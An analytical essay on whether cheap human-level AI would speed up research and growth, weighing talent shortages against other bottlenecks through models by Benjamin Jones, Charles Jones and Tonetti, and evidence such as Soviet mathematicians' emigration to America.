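# Cheap human-level AI and the shortage of talent: are organisations short of able workers, or of problems for them to solve?

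## The question, and four things "lacking problems" can mean

Cognitive labour is work such as writing, coding, analysing or deciding, which needs no physical action. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing part of it. Economists, AI developers and their critics disagree about what will happen if these systems can do the work of capable engineers and researchers for much less than those people earn. Optimists hold that organisations are short of able workers, so a cheap and nearly unlimited supply would raise output enormously. Sceptics reply that large organisations already employ many able people and use them badly, and would gain little from adding more if they cannot find good work for the ones they have.

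### The sceptical argument of 2019 and its replies

The sceptical case predates present AI systems. In an online debate in 2019, its defenders argued that general intelligence already exists in about 7.7 billion people, most of whom an employer can hire for under two dollars an hour. These people can learn new skills and teach one another. Yet the defenders said that nobody complains of a severe shortage of humans, and that hardly anyone would answer "more births" if asked what would most improve the future. They asked why artificial minds should help if 70 billion people would not be much better than seven billion, and why hundreds of millions of people with sound minds fail to find work if mental labour is so valuable.

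The sceptics argued that progress is limited by tools, resources and time. Bronze Age smiths were clever enough to make steel, but they lacked a hot enough furnace, a way to measure the carbon in the iron and a trade network to bring the materials together. If Max Planck had been born among Neolithic hunters, he would have become a clever hunter. In a later version of the argument, a physicist analyses every result perfectly but must still wait for the next shipment of niobium.

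This conflates the claim that organisations waste ability with the claim that they lack equipment and materials. If they waste ability, better management would raise output immediately with the staff and equipment they already have, whereas even a perfectly run laboratory that lacks furnaces and niobium has to wait for them.

Critics answered that machines need not resemble the two-dollar worker. They might think faster, cost less, cooperate better or simply be more able, and a firm can copy one good model but must recruit and train each person separately. The critics also argued that extra minds could be worth having even if their returns were disappointing. If ten times as many researchers produced only twice the progress, progress would still have doubled. One critic compared intelligence to the speed of a vehicle. Loading and stopovers also affect how long an Atlantic crossing takes,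 but aeroplanes still shortened it. Others argued that machines might reduce waste itself. Much effort inside a corporation goes into what suits each employee, and there might be less of this waste if machines took over management, or if firms could select and promote them more reliably than people.

The point about returns refutes the conclusion that human-level AI would be useless, but does not show how large the gain would be. The reply about management assumes that organisations would let machines reorganise them.

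Some of the sceptics' premises have proved wrong. In 2019 they doubted that anyone could build or even test such a machine, and thought that the range of tasks machine learning could do had hardly widened in forty years. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, could manage only software tasks that take a person a few seconds, while the models of late 2025 completed half of those that take a few hours. By January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90% of the programming for the AI developer Anthropic's products. In summer 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, as the economist Noah Smith recounts in the newsletter Noahpinion.

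The premise that people are cheaper than AI models is now only partly true. Ord calculated each model's hourly cost by dividing what it costs on a task by the hours a person would need for the same task. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, each at its most economical task length, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. On tasks near the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time, though Ord suspects that the prices used for OpenAI's models were too high.

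METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, turned this comparison into a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than AI. Its test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that each further 1% of speed cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, or about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000, had so far contributed little, but they started from a program that people had already sped up many times, so the easy gains were gone. For much ordinary coding, then, AI is now cheaper than an engineer. The two-dollar worker is the wrong comparison, because few people at that wage could do the engineer's job.

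AI results have not overturned the claim about tools, resources and time, or the claim about waste. Smith remarks that daily life and employment look much as they did, and that productivity growth has been decent but unremarkable. AI is also not yet a full substitute for an employee. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and the messy work of dealing with staff, suppliers and paperwork among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

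### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the best-known statement of the optimistic view, though it concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the answer, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Each copy works ten to a hundred times faster than a person, carries out projects of days or weeks unaided, and can order materials or direct experiments through a computer. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that such systems might arrive within one to two years (reported in Fortune, 2026).

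Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He thinks it is more useful to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by recruiting more pilots. Amodei lists several things that may limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments must follow one another; missing data; systems too chaotic for anyone to predict; laws and habits; and the laws of physics. These limits are severe in the short run, but he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment.

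Amodei does take a position on biology, where he thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more. These discoveries, typically new techniques for measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. His evidence is that the same few people make them repeatedly, often on small budgets, and that many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

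That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it would fit equally well if talented people were already there and institutions failed to recognise what they had found. Amodei adds that promising work often stalled for years because the scientific community would not support it, and mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines. If more researchers of the same quality had applied to the same committees, they might have been refused too.

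"Returns to intelligence" also covers two changes, making each worker smarter and adding more workers. The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured that intelligence has an upper bound of efficiency and that clever humans are already fairly near it. Smith argues that even if Chollet is right, a firm that wants more cognitive work can build more computing capacity, whereas it cannot build more people. The dispute about organisations is mostly about adding workers, and an economist would describe it in terms of marginal product.

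### What a talent bottleneck is

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. An organisation has a talent bottleneck when spending more on capable workers would raise output more than spending the same amount on any other input. Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more useful, so that the scarcer one limits output. Planes and pilots are complements, and so are writing software and checking it.

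Suppose a team has one programmer, who writes ten changes to a program each week, and one reviewer, who can check six. Every change must be checked before release, so the team releases six a week, the smaller of the two numbers.

| Staff | Written per week | Reviewable per week | Released per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writer, one reviewer | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Two writers, one reviewer | 20 | 6 | 6 |
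| One writer, two reviewers | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Two writers, two reviewers | 20 | 12 | 12 |

The marginal product of a second writer is zero. The team still releases six changes a week, and the only visible effect is that the queue of unchecked changes grows by fourteen a week instead of four. Even a thousand unpaid writers would not raise the number released. A second reviewer on the same salary would add four released changes a week. But these results depend on the current staff. Once there are two reviewers, writing is the scarce activity, and a second writer adds two released changes a week.

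It also depends on who may do what. Suppose that both members of the original team can do either job at the speeds given. Each change then takes a tenth of a week to write and a sixth of a week to review, and if they share out the work sensibly they can finish seven and a half changes a week. The team was losing a fifth of its possible output to its division of labour. A third person as flexible as the other two would lift the figure to eleven and a quarter. So the same three people can look like a team with a useless surplus or a team that gains from every recruit, depending on how the manager assigns them. Cheap machines raise the same issue: what they add turns on whether the firm trusts them to review as well as to write. (Delays in review are something researchers have measured in real firms that adopted AI tools.)

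Now suppose that customers want only five changes a week. The team then has more writers and more reviewers than it needs. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams that mix people and AI agents. Agents in the simulation go to waste when the list of wanted features is empty, or when there are more agents than the human developers can supervise. Some agents cost money only when they produce something, while others carry a flat weekly charge, which the team pays even when an extra agent no longer improves the result. Idle agents alone are not enough to show whether a team lacks work or supervisors, and the remedy for one shortage does not help with the other.

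### Four ways to lack problems

When people say that an organisation has run short of problems rather than talent, they may mean any of four things.

They may mean that no problem worth solving exists. This is quite possible for a single firm with a mature product, but hard to believe of the whole world while people still die of incurable diseases. The evidence for it would be that able people with money, equipment and the freedom to choose their work still find nothing to do that is worth more than it costs. Idle staff alone would not show this, since they may be idle because they lack permission to act.

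"Lacking problems" can also mean that valuable problems exist but the organisation cannot tell which they are. Evidence for this would include large differences in value between projects that managers or referees had ranked about equally, and rejected ideas that later succeeded elsewhere. CRISPR's long delay is an example, if Amodei's account of it is right. The failed ideas in the NanoGPT contest are more ambiguous. Better judgement might have avoided some of them, but researchers often learn that an idea is bad only by trying it. Choosing well is cognitive labour, so cheap AI might relieve this shortage directly, provided that the organisation acts on the choice.

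An organisation may also know of a problem but not gain from solving it. A cure may be worth more to patients than a company can charge for it, and a better product may destroy the sales of an existing one. The sceptics pointed out that the strongest programmers and statisticians work mainly for firms in advertising and logistics, while makers of drugs and materials spend their hiring budgets largely on laboratory staff, sales and trials. They took this as a sign that intelligence matters little in the physical sciences, but it could as easily show where firms can turn intelligence into revenue. This second reading would gain support if people took up problems they had ignored after their rewards changed but staff and equipment did not, or if inventors accomplished more after moving to a company with no old product to protect. Cheap talent would then help newcomers most and do little for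 the firms that now employ the most talented people.

The fourth possibility is that the problem is known and worth solving, but another input is missing, such as a reviewer, a furnace, a shipment of niobium, data or a regulator's approval. Queues are the typical symptom. The strongest test is to supply the missing input without changing the staff; if output jumps, talent was not the constraint. Waiting also limits the gains from faster thinking. A project that spends half its time waiting for experiments can at best take half as long, however quickly its members think. Economists have built formal models on this idea, and *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents one that starts from Amodei's question.

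The missing input can also be knowledge. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines hardly any other company can match. The skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. No one knows them all, and even a brilliant outsider would start without them. Smith thinks AI could gather this knowledge by recording what workers do and proposing small experiments. Cheap machine labour would then help produce the input whose shortage had limited it, as Amodei expects in the long run.

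In all four situations, hiring additional able people changes an organisation's output little. If output stays flat after a wave of hiring, that is good evidence against a talent bottleneck, but it barely helps identify which of the four explanations is right. Telling them apart requires cases where the rewards, the equipment, the method of choosing projects or the employer varies, not just the number of workers.

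### What high pay shows

The obvious objection to the idea that talent is in surplus is how much companies offer for it. Fortune (2025) reported that one offer to an AI researcher had exceeded $1 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that its rival Meta had offered many of his staff "giant" packages, some with signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies do not offer that much for people they can easily find elsewhere, so such pay is evidence that these researchers are scarce, or at least that the bidders think they are.

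It is much weaker evidence that the winner will use them well. A company makes the offer before the work is done, so it has to guess the work's value. Its bid depends on what the hire is worth to the company, and keeping a researcher away from a competitor can be worth a great deal even if the researcher then achieves nothing. Very high pay can also reflect the resources the person works with. Someone who makes a $10 billion research budget 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year to its owner, and would be worth far less in a laboratory with no such budget. This is another example of complementarity, and it means an organisation can pay an enormous salary while it is short of computers.

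In an interview quoted by Fortune, Altman said that far more people could make the important discoveries than the bidding suggests, and that some companies chase a small number of well-known names. He had an interest in saying so, because his company was losing staff to a richer bidder. But if he is right, the bidders lack a way to recognise able people before they become famous, and are paying for reputation.

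Low pay is also hard to interpret, because a wage shows at most what a person adds with the tools, colleagues and institutions at hand. The same person may earn many times as much after moving to a country or firm that has more of them. The sceptics of 2019 took the two-dollar wage as a sign that the world has little use for more minds, but it may reflect a lack of these resources instead.

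## What economic models predict when research labour becomes cheap

Economists use an idea production function to study how much organisations would gain if able workers became almost free, which pay cannot show. This equation links what goes into research (people, machines and existing knowledge) to the rate of progress. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, bases his 2025 model on one. His results range from a gain of 44% to one of several hundredfold. They vary mostly with how many research tasks AI can take over, and much less with how good it is at each task.

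### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into tasks. Designing a cancer drug, for instance, involves identifying a harmful mutation, working out the structure of a protein, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. Z stands for whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with that cancer, and Ż for the speed at which it improves:

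Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks j]^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is how much of task j the laboratory does. The bottleneck parameter, θ, measures how strongly the weakest task holds back the whole, and a lower θ means a stronger bottleneck. The exponent φ is positive if progress gets easier as Z rises and negative if it gets harder. The constant ζ covers everything else that affects how productive research is.

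In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some. "Machines" include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more of it done per dollar than a person would. The laboratory has a fixed budget, pays the market price for people and machines, and divides the money to make progress as fast as possible. AI's contribution then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and θ.

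### Three kinds of average

The expression in square brackets is an average, and θ determines which kind. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a machine changes how much of one gets done while the other stays at one unit.

| Output of the changed task | Arithmetic mean (θ = 1) | Geometric mean (θ = 0) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
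| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Without limit | Without limit | Without limit | 2 |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two numbers, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The harmonic mean is two divided by the sum of their reciprocals, here 2 ÷ (1 + 1/100). This is the right average for speeds, so instant thinking can only double the pace of a project that spends half its time waiting. Computer scientists use the same rule, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

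Errors also matter more when θ is low. In *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) told an audience at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that 98% is an excellent score on an exam, where marks are added up, but a rocket doesn't fly if 2% of its parts fail. A model's average test score may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would add to a project in which every step has to work.

### Better machines on the tasks they already do

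Labour accounts for about two thirds of spending on research and development (R&D) in American and OECD statistics. Jones treats the remaining third as the machines' share and assumes that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. With θ = −1, progress then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25.

The gain is squared because the laboratory benefits in two ways. When θ is −1 and the laboratory divides its money well, a task that takes a third of the budget also accounts for a third of what slows the project down. Removing that third makes the project 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the money it used to pay for the machines on researchers, which buys 1.5 times as much of everything they do. Together, the two gains make the project 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

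By Jones's formula, machines ten times as good as today's would speed progress up 1.68 times, and machines a hundred times as good would speed it up 2.04 times. Infinitely good machines would add little more. Ten and a hundred times are the ends of the range of speeds that Amodei imagines for his geniuses. For small improvements, the gain in the rate of progress is the improvement multiplied by the machines' share of spending. That share is a third, so machines that are 1% better raise the rate of progress by a third of 1%.

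Even 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because much of the non-labour third goes on buildings, materials and instruments that software cannot replace. If AI does half of the non-labour tasks infinitely well, a sixth of spending drops out of the calculation and the factor is 1 ÷ (5/6)², or 1.44. That would still make a large difference over time. Jones calculates that if growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about the same proportional increase, people would be some 50 times richer after 150 years. At 1.8% they would be about 15 times richer.

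If machines of this kind were perfect, the laboratory would spend nothing on them and its whole budget on the tasks that only people can do. Its talent bottleneck would be more severe than before, and it would gain more from each additional researcher.

### More tasks for machines

AI can also take over work that people do now. Jones's general formula for θ = −1 covers both kinds of change:

Gain in progress = 1 ÷ [s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) ÷ (γ√λ) + ρ(1 − s)]²

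In this formula, s is the machines' initial share of spending (one third) and γ is their initial share of tasks, which Jones sets at one half. Machines become λ times as good, and people keep a fraction ρ of their current tasks. If machines become infinitely good, the first term in the brackets vanishes, leaving only ρ × 2/3.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Largest possible gain |
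|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The share of research tasks that machines can do therefore matters more than how well they do them. Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as the threshold for "transformative" AI, since the industrial revolution raised growth 10 to 20 times. If machines take over less than about half of human research tasks, they cannot reach that threshold however good they become. If they take over 60%, they would have to be about a hundred times as good as now, and at 80% about ten times.

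Taking over tasks does not help by itself, however. A machine that costs exactly as much as a person for the same work adds nothing, and if every task went to such machines, progress would not speed up at all. Jones's starting figures imply that machines already do their half of the tasks at a quarter of what people would cost. Extending the same advantage to all the remaining tasks, with no further improvement, would raise progress 2.25 times. (It is a coincidence that this matches the figure for infinitely good machines.)

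### If AI could do everything that researchers do

Optimists assume that AI can do all the work of a capable researcher cheaply. Under this assumption, ρ in Jones's formula is zero and the gain becomes 2.25 × λ, which has no upper limit. Machines ten times as good as today's would multiply progress by 22.5, and machines a thousand times as good would multiply it by 2,250.

This result is less favourable than it looks, because λ applies to every machine in the laboratory, so telescopes, clinical trials and chemical supplies must improve as fast as the software. Suppose instead that AI takes over everything researchers do, while the other third of spending buys what it buys today. Jones does not work out this case, but it follows from his equations. With θ = −1, the gain depends on the cost of AI as follows.

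| Cost of AI compared with researchers, for the same work | Gain in progress |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.9 times |
| One tenth | 3.4 times |
| One hundredth | 6.3 times |
| Nothing | 9 times |

Free and unlimited research talent would make progress nine times as fast on the same budget. That gain is enormous by historical standards, and it contradicts the view that more talent would change little. It is still finite, because research also needs inputs that AI cannot supply, and the whole budget would then go on those. The maximum speed-up is one divided by the square of these inputs' share of spending before talent becomes free. A share of one third gives the ninefold gain, while a field with a share of 5% could speed up 400 times and one with a share of two thirds only 2.25 times. Jones therefore expects the largest gains in pure mathematics and software, where cognition is nearly the whole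 job, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

The premise also covers much work that is not cognitive. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists. It judged that six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was among these six. The other tasks include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. If the six tasks accounted for six fourteenths of researchers' pay, and AI did them for free while all else stayed the same, Jones's equation implies that medical research would go about twice as fast. This rough figure is probably too low by now, because Epoch AI made its list when models were much worse at long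 projects, and it counted planning and directing a study among the tasks that reasoning alone could not handle.

Some of Jones's simplifications make the gains from AI look larger. He assumes a laboratory can buy more of any input at today's price, which is reasonable for one laboratory, or for AI that affects only R&D, about 3% of the economy. If all laboratories tried to spend their savings on microscopes and trials at once, the price of both would rise. And money cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Jones also cites evidence that φ is below 1 for economic growth and for computer chips, which means that the growth rate would fall back somewhat after the initial gains, as the easier improvements ran out.

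The calculation may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it holds the productivity of the other inputs fixed, whereas Amodei expects AI to improve those inputs too.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these figures depend on θ, and not mildly. The next table repeats two of the earlier calculations with other values.

| θ | Machines become perfect at their present tasks | Free AI does all of researchers' work, other inputs unchanged |
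|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 27 times |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 9 times |
| −2.3 | 1.8 times | 4.8 times |

As θ approaches zero, both gains grow without limit. So it matters a good deal where the figure of −1 comes from.

The main source is a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They used a production function of the same form and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, based on how results varied with the people who took part. Their estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

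That is good evidence that a weak member holds back a research team, but weaker evidence about machines. As Jones acknowledges, the study measured differences between people. Co-authors often share tasks, and they choose each other, so their joint record may not show what happens when software takes over one task completely. An estimate based on people who are several times as productive as their colleagues may also not hold for a machine that is a million times as productive.

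Jones offers some support for a θ below zero from the history of research machines. A computer finishes in a minute the matrix calculation for one large regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved one hard step of drug design, but many experimental steps remained. If θ were zero or higher, improvements this large should have made progress explode.

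This argument is stronger evidence against high values of θ than for a value of −1. Nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, and research may have become harder at the same time, which would hide part of the machines' contribution. New tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion that Jones cites, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a high share of the research.

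An experiment that varied what machines could do would give a better estimate of θ. Jones suggests building on benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that a grader can mark one by one. In 2025 the best AI system managed 21% of them. Researchers could give AI only some of the steps and measure how much this sped up the replication of whole papers. The estimate would apply to this kind of work, though not to drug trials.

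### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research does not speed up economic growth in the same proportion, because the economy has other bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a comparison by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who did not co-author the model above. The computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. American growth stayed at about 2% a year throughout that period.

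*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, calls the slow tasks "weak links". It describes bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Its preferred value of 0.3 corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones assumes for research. That value is based on many estimates of how far capital can replace labour, and on spending on computers. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. When an input becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other inputs must be holding output back.

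They calculate small gains in output from perfect automation. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for half of all paid human work, their stand-in for all cognitive labour, would raise output by about 18%. This calculation assumes that people whose work is automated do no other work, whereas Benjamin Jones allows them to move to other tasks. If all those people moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 50%.

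Automation is important despite these small numbers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Machines improve much faster than people, so performance on a task improves faster once machines take it over. The estimate supports the finding that breadth matters most, but not independently, because it also assumes strong bottlenecks. It relies too on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks had been automated in each year. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

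In their projections, the two authors let machines take over tasks in both research and ordinary production, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which the authors put at 0.5% a year.

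Critics mostly dispute the pace of automation. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses, because it predicts earlier automation than Charles Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the overall disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

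The critics have a point about the starting assumptions. Machines at first take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the slower scenario and 4% in the faster one. Even at a steady 4%, people would still be doing half of those tasks 17 years later. If AI could soon do everything a remote worker can do, the change would be much more sudden, and these scenarios cannot rule that out. They do show that if a sudden change were confined to cognitive work, output would still be limited by everything else that production requires.

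### Is research the best use of cheap talent?

Epoch AI's objection to the optimistic case is that a technology able to automate all R&D would be worth more in ordinary jobs, though it grants that automating R&D alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. American output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 points of this, or a fifth, to private and public R&D together. About half came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends some 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so AI that could replace both would save more money outside R&D.

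The comparison of wage bills is persuasive for the first years of cheap AI, and it explains why a company that sells AI might aim at office work before biology. The one-fifth figure is less persuasive, because much of the capital that made workers more productive consisted of machines that somebody first had to invent, and this method counts their contribution as investment. Benjamin Jones makes the case for R&D with the example of a journey from Illinois to California, which took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes less than five hours by air. No amount of investment in wagons would have achieved that. But Epoch AI calculates that even if R&D caused all growth in TFP, as some economists assume, a 1% rise in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% rise in labour.

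Jones and Epoch AI agree that firms capture only part of the value of their research. Jones estimates that each dollar of R&D brings society at least five dollars, and concludes that countries spend far too little on it. Epoch AI argues that AI companies have less reason to use their systems for research because most of the benefit goes to others. Cheap talent lowers the cost of research that was unprofitable before, but it does not change who receives the benefit.

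### The problem that comes with the model

None of these models can test the sceptics' main complaint, that organisations use able people badly. Benjamin Jones takes the goal Z as given and assumes that the laboratory divides its budget optimally. His model therefore rules out a laboratory with idle chemists and too few microscopes, because it would already have moved money from chemists to microscopes. He analyses only one of the four meanings of "lacking problems", the lack of another input.

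The constant ζ in the equation could reflect how well a laboratory chooses its projects. Suppose two laboratories have the same staff, machines and budget, but one has twice the ζ because it chooses better projects. Perfect machines would speed up both 2.25 times, because ζ cancels when one compares progress before and after. The worse laboratory could have nearly matched that gain without any AI, by choosing projects as well as the other and doubling its progress. So even if every multiple in this section were right, the sceptics could still be right about the waste from bad choices.

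Jones lists defining a research question among the tasks of research, but his model weights each task roughly by its cost. If a laboratory spends 2% of its budget on deciding what to study, perfect decisions would speed it up by only 4%. In practice, a team that works for five years on the wrong protein has also wasted the 98% it spent on everything else. The equation can represent a laboratory that puts too little work into choosing questions, but not one that chooses the wrong question and then carries out the research well.

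In the San Francisco talk, Jones says more about how researchers choose problems, though he does not include this in his equation. He compares research to walking along an endless corridor of closed doors. Each door takes substantial resources to open, and most lead to a broom cupboard, but a few lead to a palace. Researchers search near what they already know, and they have good reason to. Hill and colleagues, including Jones, find that papers and patents have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An organisation may therefore know of a more valuable problem but be unable to move its experts to it without losing much of what makes them useful. AI trained on the literature of every field might avoid this penalty. GNoME, a DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known.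 In Jones's comparison, this labels many of the doors, but somebody still has to decide which to open.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) treats the choice of what to research as a weak link that remains with people. Computers invert matrices quickly, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If so, judgement about problems becomes scarcer and more valuable as the rest of research gets cheaper. If AI learns to judge as well as the best scientists, the weak link becomes whoever has to approve and pay for the project.

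*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy organisation in Washington, argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation, however many artificial scientists produce them. The usual models predict that more researchers mean more growth. EIG challenges these models by pointing out that the world has already added a great many researchers.

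## What happened when the supply of researchers changed

The fullest evidence for EIG's objection comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. But the paper describes a long trend, which cannot show what the extra people contributed because so much else changed over the same decades. Better evidence of their contribution comes from natural experiments, in which a migration, an expulsion or a lottery changed the number of able workers in some places but not others.

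### Eighteen times the research for the same rate of progress

Bloom and colleagues start from a simple identity:

Rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

Research effort here means spending on research divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by effort.

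Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or some 35% growth a year. That rate stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2014, while research effort on chips grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Research productivity has fallen by more than that, by a factor of 41, because economic growth also slowed. They calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

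"Productivity" here means percentage growth. A 35% improvement in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than a 35% improvement in 1971, so a researcher's contribution, counted in transistors, rose.

The 18-fold figure has two possible explanations. Each doubling may now take 18 times as much work, with every researcher working as well as ever. Or a doubling may be no harder than before, and 17 of every 18 researchers are wasting their time. Either explanation, or any mixture of the two, would produce the same numbers, because research productivity is calculated as a remainder, which falls whether problems get harder or organisations get worse at using people.

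For chips, falling returns are the more plausible explanation. The industry published shared plans that set out the next technical steps, and customers paid well for each improvement, so manufacturers almost certainly had both a known problem and a reason to solve it. Rival firms may still have duplicated one another's work. The sceptics have a stronger case in the economy-wide figures. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, partly because firms sometimes file them mainly to obstruct competitors. But if Fort and colleagues are right, much of the slowdown had causes outside research, and more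 researchers would not have prevented that part.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

For about seventy years the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two communities specialised in different fields. Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. There was barely one newcomer for every hundred mathematicians already there, but from 1992 to 2008 the newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. They came to write about 12% of American papers in the fields where Soviet mathematics had been strongest.

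Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans who had worked in these fields with Americans who had not, before and after 1992. The output of someone whose earlier work perfectly matched the Soviet mix of fields fell by 0.13 papers a year relative to someone whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of an average American's output. Few people were close to a perfect match, so the typical loss was much smaller. The quarter of Americans whose work most closely matched the Soviet mix also wrote almost a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited tenth. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they did not write more of these highly cited papers than before.

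Universities had hardly any new posts to offer. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the leading 82 departments it fell. Federal funding for mathematical research declined slightly during the decade. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all refused. Young Americans suffered most. Many moved to lesser universities or stopped publishing, and unemployment among new PhDs reached 12% in 1991.

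To see whether American mathematics as a whole had grown, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the existing workforce would have published without the newcomers.

| Period | Expected papers a year | Written by Americans | Written by émigrés | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

The evidence for complete displacement comes mainly from the 1990s, when the Americans' shortfall was larger than the émigrés' entire output. Over the longer period, the total was 284 papers a year above expectation, with a standard error of 166, so the increase could be chance. But the data also cannot rule out an increase of 432, the figure expected if the émigrés had displaced nobody. Americans in the least exposed fields published more than expected in both periods, so part of the change may have been a shift between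 fields.

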